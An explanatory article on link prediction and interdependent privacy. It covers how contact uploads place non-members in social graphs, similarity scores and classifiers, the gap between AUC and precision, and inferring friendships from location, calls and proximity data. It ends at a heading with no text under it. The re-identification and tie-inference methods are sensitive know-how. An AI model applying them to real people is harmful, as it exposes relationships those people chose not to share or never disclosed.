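# Inferring friendships from social graphs, and what it exposes about people who never shared them

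## What is a social graph, and how do people who never joined end up in it?

A social graph is a record of people and the ties between them. Social networks and messaging apps routinely keep one because they need it to decide whose posts to show to whom. Researchers draw each person as a dot, or node, and each tie as a line between two nodes. A tie can be a confirmed friendship, an entry in an address book, or some other sign that two people know each other. No social graph is complete, but programs can search one for pairs who probably know each other even though it shows no tie between them. Researchers call this link prediction, and most users have seen the results as a list of suggested friends. The same kind of guess can also reveal a friendship that someone deliberately hid, or one between two people who never opened an account.

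A person's degree is the number of ties they have. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) counted 68.7 billion friendships among the 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011. The average degree was around 190 and the median was 99, because a small group with many hundreds or thousands of friends raised the average. Link prediction works because two people are far more likely to be tied if they have at least one common neighbour, meaning a person tied to both of them. Two Facebook users picked at random had about a one in 3.8 million chance of being friends, while two friends of a user with 100 friends had a 14% chance.

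### Seven people and one service

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are members of a service, meaning they have accounts on it. Nora, Omar and Pia are non-members. Ana, Ben and Carla are friends with one another on the service, and Ben is also friends with Dev. All four members then let the service copy the address books on their phones, which is called a contact upload. These uploads add the three non-members to the service's data.

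| Person | Status | Confirmed friendships | Ties from address books | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | member | Ben, Carla | Nora, Omar | 4 |
| Ben | member | Ana, Carla, Dev | Nora, Omar | 5 |
| Carla | member | Ana, Ben | Nora | 3 |
| Dev | member | Ben | Omar, Pia | 3 |
| Nora | non-member | none | Ana, Ben, Carla | 3 |
| Omar | non-member | none | Ana, Ben, Dev | 3 |
| Pia | non-member | none | Dev | 1 |

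That makes eleven ties, seven of which involve someone who never signed up. Ana and Dev are not friends on the service, but they have two common neighbours: Ben, who is friends with both, and Omar, whose number they both have. Omar counts as much as Ben does, even though Omar has no account.

*One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) starts from a "latent social graph" of everyone in society and all their acquaintances. Nobody can observe the whole graph, but a service can observe two parts of it: the friendships that two members have both confirmed, and members' "unilateral declarations" about non-members. A non-member whose contact details no member has uploaded does not appear in the service's data.

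### One tie, two people

The tie between Ana and Nora is a fact about both of them, but Ana can share it without asking Nora, who may never find out. Nora gave Ana her phone number, presumably so that Ana could call her. Ana can share it without acting in bad faith. "People giving contact lists, they're not doing anything wrong," the computational social scientist David Garcia says in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

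Privacy researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases where one person's privacy depends on what other people decide to share. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect such information, lists address books among its everyday examples. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, call a dependency tie-based when an observer learns about a person through her relationships, as distinct from generalising from strangers who resemble her. An address book is a clear tie-based case because Ana is sharing the relationship itself.

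Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, surveyed 463 people in Germany and the Netherlands who manage their contacts with Google or Apple. In the survey, 90.5% said that at least one app on their phone had access to their address book, and a third of that group said ten or more apps did. In a second study, 118 Americans let the researchers read their Google contacts, and the median address book held 69 people. Neither group is a cross-section of the public, and the second included only people willing to show researchers their contacts for a few dollars. Permission to read an address book also does not prove that an app sent a copy anywhere.

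Outsiders can seldom see which users upload their contacts. As a proxy, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, counted a user as sharing contacts if that user had ever tweeted from Twitter's iPhone or Android app. More than 78% of the users in their data met this test, which may well be an overestimate, since the method assumes that everyone who used the app shared their contacts.

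Even much lower rates make it hard to stay out of the graph, because a person stays out only if everyone who has their number declines to upload their contacts. If 69 people have the number and each uploads their contacts with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^69. That chance is 50% when *p* is 1%, and 99.9% when *p* is 10%. The true figures would be somewhat lower because friends tend to have similar habits.

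A phone contact is weaker evidence than a confirmed friendship. People save numbers for plumbers, former landlords and others they no longer remember. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants could not recognise the names of 29% of their own contacts. The evidence is also one-sided, because Dev having Pia's number doesn't show that Pia has Dev's.

Nora becomes a single node, rather than three unrelated contacts, because all three phones list the same number for her. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues point out that a contact card with both a number and an email address also shows that the two belong to one person, so a company can merge whatever it had filed under each.

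An OpenAI help page from February 2026, written for people who do not use its services, describes how the company handles imported contacts. When a user imports contacts, OpenAI receives phone numbers but no names or email addresses. It stores each number as a hash, a coded string computed from the number, and associates it with the user who uploaded it. It may keep the hash of someone without an account so that it can make the match if that person ever joins. This record links the user to a non-member, even without a name. Matching requires the same number to produce the same hash every time, so Nora's hash would be the same whether it came from Ana's phone or Ben's.

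The social network Bluesky, by contrast, matches two people only if each has the other's number and both have opted in (Bluesky, 2025). In the design the company published beforehand, Bluesky's *Request For Comments*, the database entry for Ana and Nora is a single hash computed from their two numbers together. The database therefore still stores the one-sided tie, which can be matched if Nora joins. But Ana's entry and Ben's entry have nothing visible in common, so Nora is hardly a node in the database even though she has ties there. To discover that Ana and Ben both know the same person, someone would need Bluesky's secret keys and would have to run through billions of candidate numbers.

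### Disclosure, inference and re-identification

When Ana uploads an address book that contains Nora's number, she discloses their tie. The entry may be years out of date, but it came from someone who knew of the tie, so no program had to infer it.

Inference means that a program guesses a tie nobody supplied. Suppose the service concludes from the eleven ties in the table that Nora and Omar probably know each other, although neither they nor Ana or Ben told it so. The guess comes with a probability and can be wrong. If it is wrong, the service holds a false statement about two people who have no account through which to notice it. Security researchers call the guess a link inference attack when somebody wanted to keep the tie private.

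A company might remove the names from its social graph before passing it to researchers. Someone could then re-identify a node, or work out who it represents, from its position in the graph. In a simple example from *Anonymous group structure algorithm based on community structure*, an attacker who knows that a person has four friends, two of whom know each other, looks for the one node that fits.

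People in the seven-person graph are just as easy to identify. Without names, Ben is still the only node with five ties, Ana the only one with four and Pia the only one with one. If the publisher also leaves out the address books, Ben and Dev still stand out among the four members, with three ties and one. But Ana and Carla become interchangeable. Each is tied to Ben and to the other, so an attacker couldn't tell them apart even by knowing who is friends with whom. How exposed a person is therefore depends on how unusual their position is and how much of the graph gets out. An attacker who puts a name to a node learns all of its ties, including those they didn't already know.

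The term "shadow profile" can be confusing because it covers both information that a service holds about a person who did not supply it and information that the service could infer. Nora's number, stored under Ana's account, is the first kind. A guess that Nora knows Omar is the second, and the service may never have made it. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) distinguish partial shadow profiles, about things that members chose not to share, from full ones, about people with no account. They used data from the defunct network Friendster to test whether a service could have built either kind, and they state that they have no evidence that shadow profiles exist. Their experiment on old network data cannot show what companies have actually recorded.

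### Who is exposed

Non-members are the clearest case of people who never shared their friendships. Nora agreed to no terms and has no settings page. The service itself is most likely to infer who her friends are, because it has its members' address books.

Hiding a friend list conceals it only from outsiders, since the service still has the member's ties. Even that protection is imperfect, because every friendship appears on two lists. If Carla hides her list but her friends Ana and Ben leave theirs open, anyone can read both of her friendships from their lists without inferring anything. An outsider has to guess only when both friends hide their lists. According to Sarigol and colleagues, most Friendster users left their friend lists public, so the privacy of a member who hid theirs depended heavily on their friends' settings.

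Pseudonymous members, by contrast, want to hide who they are, though their ties may be visible. Suppose Dev uses an invented name. Someone who knows from another source who Dev's friends are can look for an account with matching ties. A contact upload can identify Dev faster. If Dev registered with a phone number that Ben has saved, and Ben uploads those contacts, the service can suggest the account to Ben, who knows the number is Dev's.

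The last group never appears in anything the company publishes. A company can train a model on its social graph and let customers query the model without releasing the graph. One common type of model, the graph neural network, computes its output for each person partly from the data of the people tied to them. If Ana and Ben are tied, the output for Ana depends partly on Ben's data, and someone who studies enough outputs may be able to infer the tie. If Ana closed her account, that alone would not remove her ties from a model the company had already trained.

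A person can belong to several of these groups, and the protections differ for each. For example, hiding a friend list doesn't protect Nora, and removing the names from a published graph doesn't protect someone whose ties were used in a model.

### The three missing pairs

Seven people make 21 pairs. The service has a tie for eleven of them and none for the other ten, and some of those gaps are more informative than others. Ana and Dev could have become friends on the service at any time but didn't, and the same is true of Carla and Dev. In five other pairs, a member uploaded an address book that didn't include the non-member. For example, Carla doesn't have Omar's number, and Dev doesn't have Nora's. In all seven cases, the missing tie is at least weak evidence that the two people don't know each other.

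The service has no direct evidence of whether Nora, Omar and Pia know each other, because none of them has ever uploaded anything. (Contact cards have a field for related people, so Ana could have listed Omar as Nora's brother, but this example assumes nobody did.) The service can only infer which of the three know each other from who has their numbers and which of those people are friends.

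## How does a program guess that two people know each other, and how often is it right?

A program can score each of the ten untied pairs using the ties the service has, then list the pairs from the highest score to the lowest. The score usually only ranks the pairs and isn't a probability, so someone still has to decide how far down the list to count pairs as knowing each other.

### Scores from the shape of the graph

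*The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) compared most of the simple scores that researchers still use. Let Γ(x) be the set of people tied to x, and |Γ(x)| its size, called x's degree.

- Common neighbours counts the people tied to both x and y: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|.
- Jaccard's coefficient divides that count by the number of people tied to either: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / |Γ(x) ∪ Γ(y)|. People with very long contact lists share a contact with almost everyone, and the division corrects for that.
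- Adamic/Adar adds up 1 / ln |Γ(z)| over every common neighbour z. A common neighbour with few ties counts for more than one who knows everybody.
- Preferential attachment multiplies the two degrees: |Γ(x)| × |Γ(y)|. It takes no account of who the ties are with, only of the tendency for people with many ties to gain more.
- Katz counts the paths between x and y and discounts the longer ones: β × (paths of length 1) + β² × (paths of length 2) + β³ × (paths of length 3), and so on, where the damping factor β is a small number.

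Here are the scores for the three pairs of non-members and for Ana and Dev, who are members but not friends. The Katz scores use β = 0.1 and a maximum length of three.

| Score | Nora–Omar | Omar–Pia | Nora–Pia | Ana–Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jaccard | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Adamic/Adar | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Preferential attachment | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
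| Katz | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.024 |

Nora and Omar share Ana, who has four ties, and Ben, who has five, so their Adamic/Adar score is 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 5 = 1.34. Omar and Pia share only Dev, who has three ties, so their score is 1/ln 3 = 0.91. Nora and Omar have two paths of length two and five of length three between them, so their Katz score is 2 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.025.

Nora and Pia have no common neighbour, so every score that depends on one gives them zero. Katz still counts the chain from Nora to Ben to Dev to Pia, and gives them 0.001. That is very weak evidence that they know each other, but it distinguishes them from two people with no connection.

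Adamic/Adar ranks Ana and Dev as the pair most likely to know each other because one of their common neighbours, Omar, has only three ties, whereas Jaccard and Katz rank Nora and Omar first.

All of these formulas also ignore who uploaded an address book. Carla and Nora have interchangeable positions in the graph, since each is tied to Ana, to Ben and to the other, so any score computed from the ties alone must rate Carla and Omar exactly as highly as Nora and Omar. But Carla uploaded her address book and Omar wasn't in it, while Nora never uploaded anything. A service would have to record that difference separately to make better guesses.

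Another family of scores uses random walks. Suppose a walker starts at Nora and at each step moves to a random person tied to the current one. The walker has a 15% chance of being at Omar after two steps. It cannot reach Pia in two steps and has about a 2% chance of being there after three. The hitting time is the average number of steps the walker needs to first reach the other person, and a short one suggests a tie. The hitting time from Nora to Omar can differ from the one from Omar to Nora, so some researchers add the two and call the total the commute time.

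Hitting times can be misleadingly short for very well-connected people, because a walker soon reaches them from almost anywhere. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried to correct for this by weighting each time by the share of a long walk spent at that person, which in the example is 23% for Ben and 5% for Pia. Another problem is that the walker can wander into distant parts of the graph. Rooted PageRank, adapted from a method for ranking web pages, addresses this by sending the walker back to the start with a fixed probability at each step. It scores the other person by how much time the walker spends at that person.

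### An early test on physicists

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested the scores on scientists who write papers together, using five fields of physics from an online archive. They linked any two scientists who had written a paper together. Each program used the papers from 1994 to 1996 to predict which pairs would first write together in 1997 to 1999. The test included only scientists with at least three papers in each period. Condensed matter physics had 1,150 new pairs, so the researchers took each program's top 1,150 guesses for that field and checked how many were right.

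Random guesses would have been right 0.15% of the time in condensed matter and 0.48% in astrophysics, with the other three fields in between. In some fields, several scores did 40 to 50 times better than random guessing. In condensed matter, Adamic/Adar did 55 times better, compared with 41 times for counting common neighbours. In astrophysics, no score did better than counting common neighbours, which was 18 times better than random guessing. Preferential attachment did only 5 to 15 times better across the five fields.

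Despite these multiples, most of the guesses were wrong. At 55 times chance, 92 of the 1,150 guesses (8%) were right. The best result in any field was about 16%.

How far a method beats chance also depends heavily on who is in the data. Counting common neighbours did only 6 times better than chance on papers from two theoretical computer science conferences, but 147 times better on a database covering many disciplines. A random guess in the broad database usually pairs people from unrelated fields, so almost any sensible method looks impressive by comparison.

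Two people with a common neighbour were more likely to form a tie, but most new ties were between people without one. In condensed matter physics, 5,145 pairs had a co-author in common but had not yet written together. Of these, 190 (3.7%) later did, which is 25 times the rate for a random pair. But 83% of the field's new collaborations were between people with no co-author in common, and this share was at least 71% in every field. The Katz measure could still score such pairs, and one version of it did 5 to 31 times better than chance on them, depending on the field.

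These programs predicted which researchers would become co-authors, and co-authorship is not the same as friendship. A service that guesses whether Nora and Omar know each other has to detect a tie that may already exist.

### Training a program on known ties

The scores make different mistakes. In condensed matter, hitting time found 40 of the new collaborations, and Adamic/Adar had missed 18 of those. This suggests using several scores together and letting a program learn from known ties how much weight to give each one. Jin, Yi and Shang (2025), in *Learning-based Link Prediction Methods Integrating Network Topological Features and Embedding Representations*, describe a typical way to do this:

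1. Hide some of the known ties and label those pairs 1. Pick an equal number of untied pairs at random and label them 0.
2. Compute the scores for each labelled pair from the ties that remain visible.
3. Fit a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of scores go with a 1. Logistic regression gives each score a weight and adds them up. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.
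4. Run the classifier on the pairs whose status is unknown.

Suppose the example service hides the tie between Ana and Carla. They still share Ben and Nora, so the classifier gets a pair with two common neighbours, a Jaccard score of 2/3 and the label 1. Dev and Nora could be an untied example, with one common neighbour, a Jaccard score of 1/5 and the label 0.

Hiding the ties before computing the scores matters. He, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns*, found that a classifier sometimes did drastically worse on new pairs if the ties it learned from had also been used to compute the scores. Some pairs labelled 0 may really know each other, but this adds few errors in a large graph, where most people are strangers. Because half the training pairs were real ties, the classifier's probabilities are far too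 high for a population in which almost no pairs are tied.

A classifier can use node embeddings instead of hand-made formulas. A node embedding gives each person a list of numbers, often around a hundred, computed so that people in similar parts of the graph get similar lists. Node2vec, a widely used method, takes many random walks through the graph and treats each walk as a sentence in which the people are words. It then applies a technique from language processing that gives similar numbers to words that appear near each other. To describe a pair, a program combines the two people's lists, for example by multiplying them entry by entry or taking the differences, and passes the result to the classifier like any other set of scores.

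Graph neural networks learn the lists and the final score together. Each person starts with some numbers, such as profile data or an existing embedding. In each round, the network combines each person's numbers with those of the people they are tied to. After one round, Nora's numbers depend on Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. After two, they also depend on Omar's and Dev's, and after three on Pia's. The program then computes a score for two people from their final numbers. Training adjusts how the network combines the numbers until real ties tend to score higher than absent ones.

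Graph neural networks come in several versions. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE learns a general rule for combining data about a person's neighbours, so it can also handle people who were not in the graph during training. A service could use it on someone whose phone number first appeared in an address book yesterday.

More elaborate models do not always perform better. Jin and colleagues combined ordinary formulas with node2vec embeddings and averaged the outputs of three classifiers. On nine benchmark networks, including one from Facebook, this method scored higher than three standard graph neural networks.

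### Combining 203 predictors

*Stacking Models for Nearly Optimal Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2019) tested 203 predictors on 548 networks, the broadest comparison of its time. Of the predictors, 42 were measures computed directly from the graph, such as common neighbours, and 150 were based on embeddings. The other 11 were models that divide the network into communities and estimate how likely a tie is within or between them. The test included 124 social networks, such as friendships, along with other kinds such as protein networks and power grids.

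The researchers removed 20% of each network's ties at random and tested how well the predictors could identify them. They also tested stacking, which trains a classifier on the scores from all the predictors. To get training examples, they hid another 20% of the remaining ties. A random forest then learned which predictors were reliable for which kinds of pairs.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a method scores a random real tie above a random absent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. No single predictor was best on every network, but stacking, which combines predictors, beat the individual ones on average. The best stack had an average AUC of 0.87 across all networks and 0.98 on social networks. The best figure for biological networks was 0.83.

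Friendship graphs may be easier to predict because they contain fairly distinct communities and many triangles, or groups of three people who are all tied to one another. Ghasemian and colleagues also suggest that the reason could be that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on social networks. Prediction seems to need only a few of the 203 predictors. On the social networks, 19 of them accounted for about 90% of the importance that the random forest assigned. Across all 548 networks, stacks stopped improving after about 30 predictors.

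He and colleagues likewise found high AUCs on social networks for almost all the methods they tried. They cite a 2024 paper on embeddings by Menand and Seshadhri that made the same observation.

### Why a high AUC can go with mostly wrong guesses

An AUC of 0.98 means that the program scores a randomly chosen real tie above a randomly chosen absent one 98% of the time. In practice, absent ties vastly outnumber real ones, so far fewer than 98% of the ties it predicts may be real.

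Suppose a method examines 10,000 candidate pairs, of which 50 really know each other, and flags 90% of the real ties and only 5% of the other pairs. It finds 45 of the 50 ties, but it also flags about 498 of the 9,950 pairs who don't know each other. Its precision, the share of predicted ties that are real, is 45 out of 543, or about 8%. If the method only sorted pairs into flagged and unflagged, its AUC would still be 0.925.

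In general, if a fraction *b* of the candidates are real ties (the base rate), and a method flags a fraction *t* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, its precision is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In a test with equal numbers of real and absent ties, *b* is one half, so the method above would have a precision of 95% without any change to the method itself.

The results of Ghasemian and colleagues show how far AUC and precision can come apart on real data. These are averages over the 124 social networks, where recall is the share of the removed ties that a method found:

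| Method | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph auto-encoder (embeddings from a graph neural network) | 0.95 | 96% | 9% |
| DeepWalk (embeddings from random walks) | 0.95 | 92% | 45% |
| Stack of embedding predictors | 0.95 | 74% | 75% |
| Stack of graph measures and community models | 0.98 | 88% | 89% |

The top three rows have the same AUC, but nine in ten of the ties the auto-encoder predicted were wrong, compared with one in four for the stack of embeddings. The difference is partly due to the threshold each method used for predicting a tie. But the threshold doesn't explain all of it, because DeepWalk found a similar share of the ties to the auto-encoder with five times the precision.

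The bottom row shows that most guesses can be right when a graph has lost a random fifth of its ties, but it would be risky to expect 89% on a big service. As Ghasemian and colleagues point out, the chance that a random guess finds a missing tie is roughly inversely proportional to the number of people in the network. Facebook in 2011 had one friendship per 3.8 million pairs, so if a fifth of the friendships had been missing, about one in every 19 million pairs that looked untied would have been a real tie. The method from the worked example, applied to all of those pairs, would make more than a million wrong guesses for every right one.

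A sensible program would consider only some pairs, perhaps starting with those who have a common neighbour. Any two friends of the Facebook user with 100 friends had a 14% chance of being tied. If a fifth of the ties were missing, the chance would be about 3% for pairs that looked untied. About 37% of the pairs flagged by the same method would then be friends, assuming it still flagged only 5% of the pairs who weren't. It would probably flag more, because strangers with a friend in common look more like friends than random strangers do. The program would also miss every tie between people with no common neighbour.

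Whether 8% or 37% precision is good enough depends on the use. A list of suggested friends can be useful if one name in twelve is right, because the user ignores the others. The same precision would be a poor basis for telling an investigator that two people know each other.

### What better tests find

Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, argue that AUC can overestimate performance, and that common test designs make this worse. Researchers usually pick the unconnected pairs for a test at random, which mostly produces pairs who are far apart in the graph. Real ties tend to join people who are already close in it. A method can therefore get a high AUC by separating nearby pairs from distant ones, even if it can't tell which of two nearby pairs know each other.

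In their own tests, they compared 58 methods on data from 15 networks. They matched pairs without a tie to real ties by distance, so a real tie between people with a common neighbour was compared with pairs who also had one but no tie. They tested with equal numbers of each, and with ten pairs without a tie for every real tie.

One of the networks recorded face-to-face contacts among 113 people at a 2009 computing conference. All 533 of the later contacts in the test were between people who had already met someone in common. At a small event, most pairs who never speak have probably also met someone in common, so having a common neighbour is little help in predicting who will meet next. Kalyani I and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between scores based on common neighbours and other methods. When they measured precision with ten unconnected pairs for every real tie, methods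 that used longer paths or embeddings did significantly better than those based on common neighbours.

Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, had large language models write the prediction programs. They began with a program that ranked pairs at random. A language model repeatedly rewrote one of the better programs or merged three of them, and the system measured each new program's AUC on ten networks. The whole run cost $52.50 and produced about 1,000 working programs. They then tested the best one on networks they had not used in the search.

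The best program had an average AUC of 0.915 across 580 networks, compared with 0.783 for the best human-designed method in the comparison. It also ran faster than the stack it competed against and could handle networks with millions of ties. It used a conventional design, feeding 24 measures, most of them already familiar to researchers, to a classifier built from decision trees. A few were new, such as one comparing a person's degree with the degrees of everyone tied to them.

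A cheaper run with a different language model produced a program that used an odder clue, the difference between the numbers that label two people in a dataset. That program predicted ties noticeably worse after the researchers shuffled the labels, so a dataset's labels can evidently carry information about who is tied to whom. The program from the $52.50 run did not use the labels, and shuffling them made no difference to its predictions.

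The automatic search clearly works, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The stack that Vlaskin and Altmann used for comparison had an average AUC of 0.778 on 550 of the networks. In Ghasemian and colleagues' own tests on nearly the same collection, that kind of stack scored 0.86, or 0.88 when they tuned it for AUC. The evolved program scored 0.913 on those networks, which beats both results by a smaller margin. Vlaskin and Altmann also tested with equal numbers of real and absent ties and judged the programs by AUC, so their scores are a poor guide to how many guesses would be right on a real service. The average also covers networks of all kinds, and on social networks stacking had already reached 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

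### Are hidden ties like randomly removed ones?

Most of these tests delete ties at random and check whether a program can restore them. If the tie between Ana and Carla is deleted, Ben and Nora still connect them, and almost any method would suggest the pair. But people don't hide ties at random. Someone may hide a friendship because it lies outside their usual circle. If Ana kept a friendship with Pia off the service, the two would have no common neighbour, and most of the simple scores would be zero. Ana might instead hide her whole friend list, which would remove many ties at once.

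Xie He and colleagues tested how the pattern of missing ties affects prediction. They took 250 networks, 74 of them social, and removed ties in 20 different patterns. Some patterns removed scattered ties. Others removed people along with all their ties, or kept only what someone would find by following ties from one person to the next. On social networks, AUC (the chance that a method ranks a real missing tie above a pair with no tie) was higher when whole people were missing than when scattered ties were. Most methods became less accurate when the visible data followed long chains of people, as it might in a criminal investigation. Stacking, which combines several prediction methods, came first in 109 of 120 combinations of pattern and type of network.

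None of the 20 patterns represents a person choosing what to conceal. The programs also had to find the same random fifth of the ties in every case, and the pattern changed only what other parts of the graph they were given. The experiment therefore tested how well programs find random ties from different incomplete versions of a graph.

Researchers can also test these methods on ties that really formed later, rather than on ties removed at random. Kalyani I and colleagues did both on nine of their networks, for which they had dates. In a network of private messages between college students, 66% of the randomly removed ties were between people with a common neighbour, compared with 50% of the ties that formed later.

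The methods also ranked differently on randomly removed ties than on later ones. The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated. When methods were ranked by AUC on pairs with a common neighbour, agreement was 0.18 for the student messages, 0.27 for emails within a research organisation and 0.03 for the conference contacts. At the conference, then, how well a method did on randomly removed ties was almost no guide to how well it did on later ones. Methods trained on embeddings usually beat the simple formulas on randomly removed ties, but had no consistent advantage on later ones.

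However, once Kalyani I and colleagues had matched the pairs by distance, most methods scored higher on the later ties than on the randomly removed ones. A test on randomly removed ties can therefore understate or overstate what a program can do, and these experiments don't show which way the error would go for ties that people hid on purpose. A direct test would need a list of friendships that people had concealed, which outside researchers rarely have.

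## What besides friend lists gives a friendship away?

The methods in the previous section all start from ties that a service already has on record. Friends also leave traces when they turn up in the same places, call each other, post about the same things or split bills. *walk2friends* (Backes, Pang and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which the share of New York Facebook users who hid their friend lists rose from 17% in 2010 to more than half in 2011. But users who hid their lists could still leave their check-ins, posts that give their location, open to everyone. Phone operators and card companies can have location data on their customers without having any friend lists. *walk2friends* also notes that the US National Security Agency has collected people's locations and travel habits to find unknown associates of its existing targets.

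### Photos taken in the same place

In *Inferring social ties from geographic coincidences* (2010), David Crandall and colleagues used 38 million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with a time and a position. They divided the globe into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude, roughly 80 kilometres on a side at middle latitudes. For each pair of users, they counted the squares in which both had taken a photo within a day of each other, then checked whether the two were contacts on Flickr.

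Knight's *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* reports that two random users had a 0.0134% chance of knowing each other. The chance was 5% for users with three coincidences and nearly 60% for those with five. The squares used to define a coincidence can hold a whole city, so two people could coincide without coming within sight of each other.

A simple model of the kind Crandall's team used shows why the chance of friendship climbs so fast. Suppose 7,500 people each have one friend, and everyone visits one of 100 squares at random each day. Two strangers pick the same square 1% of the time. Friends travel together on 5% of days and choose separately on the rest, so they are in the same square on 5.95% of days. The odds that a random pair are friends start at about 1 to 7,500, and each day they are in the same square multiplies those odds by 5.95. After three such days the chance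 of friendship is still under 3%, but after five it is 50%.

The 60% figure is a precision, so it already accounts for how rare friends are among random pairs. But it applies only to pairs with five coincidences, and many friends never take photos in five of the same squares.

Crandall told Knight that the figures were probably too low, because many Flickr users hide their contacts or never list any. But people may take more photos when they are out with friends, which would make the method look better than it is. Big events have the opposite effect, because thousands of strangers photograph the same concert.

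### Why a quiet place counts for more

How much a meeting reveals depends on how easily it could have happened by chance. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of friendship after the meeting = odds before × (chance of the meeting if they are friends ÷ chance if they are strangers)

Suppose Nora and Omar each spend one afternoon in five at a large library. If they were strangers, they would both be there on 4% of afternoons. If friends would both be there on 8%, seeing them both there once only doubles the odds that they are friends. Now suppose each visits a particular mountain hut one afternoon in a thousand. Strangers would both be there one afternoon in a million and friends perhaps one in 10,000, so seeing them both there once multiplies the odds by 100.

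Repeated meetings at the library add less than this arithmetic suggests, because two students with the same timetable could coincide ten times in a fortnight without ever speaking. Ten meetings would multiply the odds by about 1,000 only if each were independent evidence. Pham, Shahabi and Liu (2013), in *EBM*, use the library as an example of where that assumption fails. They also object to any method that treats ten chance encounters in a crowded coffee shop as ten times as important as one meeting in a private office.

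Their own model measures how widely a pair's meetings are spread across places. If *P* is the share of the meetings at a given place, the diversity of the meetings is exp(−Σ *P* ln *P*), where the sum is over all the places. Five meetings in five different places have a diversity of 5. If two of the five were in the same place, the diversity is 3.8. Any number of meetings in a single place has a diversity of 1, so daily visits don't raise the diversity for the two library users.

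The model also gives less weight to meetings in crowded places. If, for example, the weight were one divided by the number of regular visitors, ten encounters in a coffee shop with 500 regulars would count for 0.02 in total, while one meeting in an office that two people use would count for 0.5. Adamic/Adar applies the same idea to friend lists, where a mutual friend with few friends counts for more.

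Pham and colleagues tested the model on Gowalla, a social network built around check-ins. When they used diversity alone, 96.5% of the ties they predicted were real, but they found few of the friendships because the location data was sparse. When they also accounted for crowding, they found 1.8 times as many.

### Friends who never checked in at the same place

In the data that Backes and colleagues used, about 30% of friends had no place in common, so a method based on meetings could not detect their friendships. The data were check-ins that Instagram users in New York, Los Angeles and London posted in 2015. The researchers kept users with at least 20 check-ins, which left 44,371 people in New York, and counted two users as friends if they followed each other.

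Their program, walk2friends, works as follows:

1. Draw a graph with people on one side and places on the other, and tie each person to the places they visited.
2. Start 20 random walks from each person. A walk goes from the person to a place, then to someone else who visited it, then to another of that person's places, and so on for 100 steps. It favours places that a person visits often.
3. Treat the walks as sentences, as node2vec does, to give each person a list of 128 numbers.
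4. Predict a friendship if two people's lists are similar enough.

The program needs no known friendships to learn from. It ignores the time of each visit, so it compares people's habits rather than looking for times when they met. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a pair of friends above a pair who aren't friends) was close to 0.8, which was 13% to 20% better than the best earlier method, depending on the city. For pairs with no place in common, its AUC was around 0.7, while the best of the earlier methods did little better than guessing. For users with as few as five check-ins, the AUC in Los Angeles was near 0.75.

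An AUC of 0.8 is not much use for picking a person's friends out of a city. At one threshold in Los Angeles, the program flagged 80% of friends and 34% of strangers. The average user there had about eight friends among the 30,679 people in the data, so an attacker would get a list of more than 10,000 names for each user, about seven of them friends. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but miss more friends. The program would be more useful to an attacker who already had a few candidates.

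Strangers who use the same shops and gym would also get similar lists, but Backes and colleagues report that home locations alone predicted friendships poorly.

### Calls, colleagues and passers-by

Call records show who chose to contact whom, which location data cannot. In *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (2009), Nathan Eagle, Sandy Pentland and David Lazer studied 94 students and staff at one university. Their phones logged calls and used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record which other participants were nearby. Using only these logs, the researchers could identify 95% of the friendships that participants reported. Friends tended to be near each other off campus and at weekends, while colleagues who weren't friends mostly met at work.

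That partly answers the objection that being near someone isn't the same as being their friend. But everyone in the study belonged to the same small community, and the phones recorded far more about them than a few check-ins would. Lazer told Northeastern University that friendship is hard to observe because "in a deep sense, it exists in someone's head". People can be friends with someone they rarely call and haven't seen for years, and those friendships won't show up in records of calls or meetings.

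Bluetooth reaches up to about ten metres, so it also picks up people who have nothing to do with each other. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution*, a study of phone users in Copenhagen, acknowledges that people that close together may not be interacting. Between October 2012 and September 2013, the participants' phones detected 153,208 different devices. There were far fewer participants than that, so the data included many people who had only been nearby.

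*Validation of a smartphone app to map social networks of proximity* (Boonstra, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) compared a phone app with wearable badges that also sense who is near whom. For four weeks, 21 people had the app on their phones and wore a badge during office hours. The app had an 8.6% chance of recording two people as close together, compared with 1.3% for the badges. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is complete agreement. Whether two colleagues appear to spend time together can therefore depend heavily on the device.

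*The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data* points out that people's survey answers about who their friends are suffer from biases, errors of perception and ambiguity. Some ties counted as false positives may be friendships that a participant forgot or understood differently.

### Combining several traces

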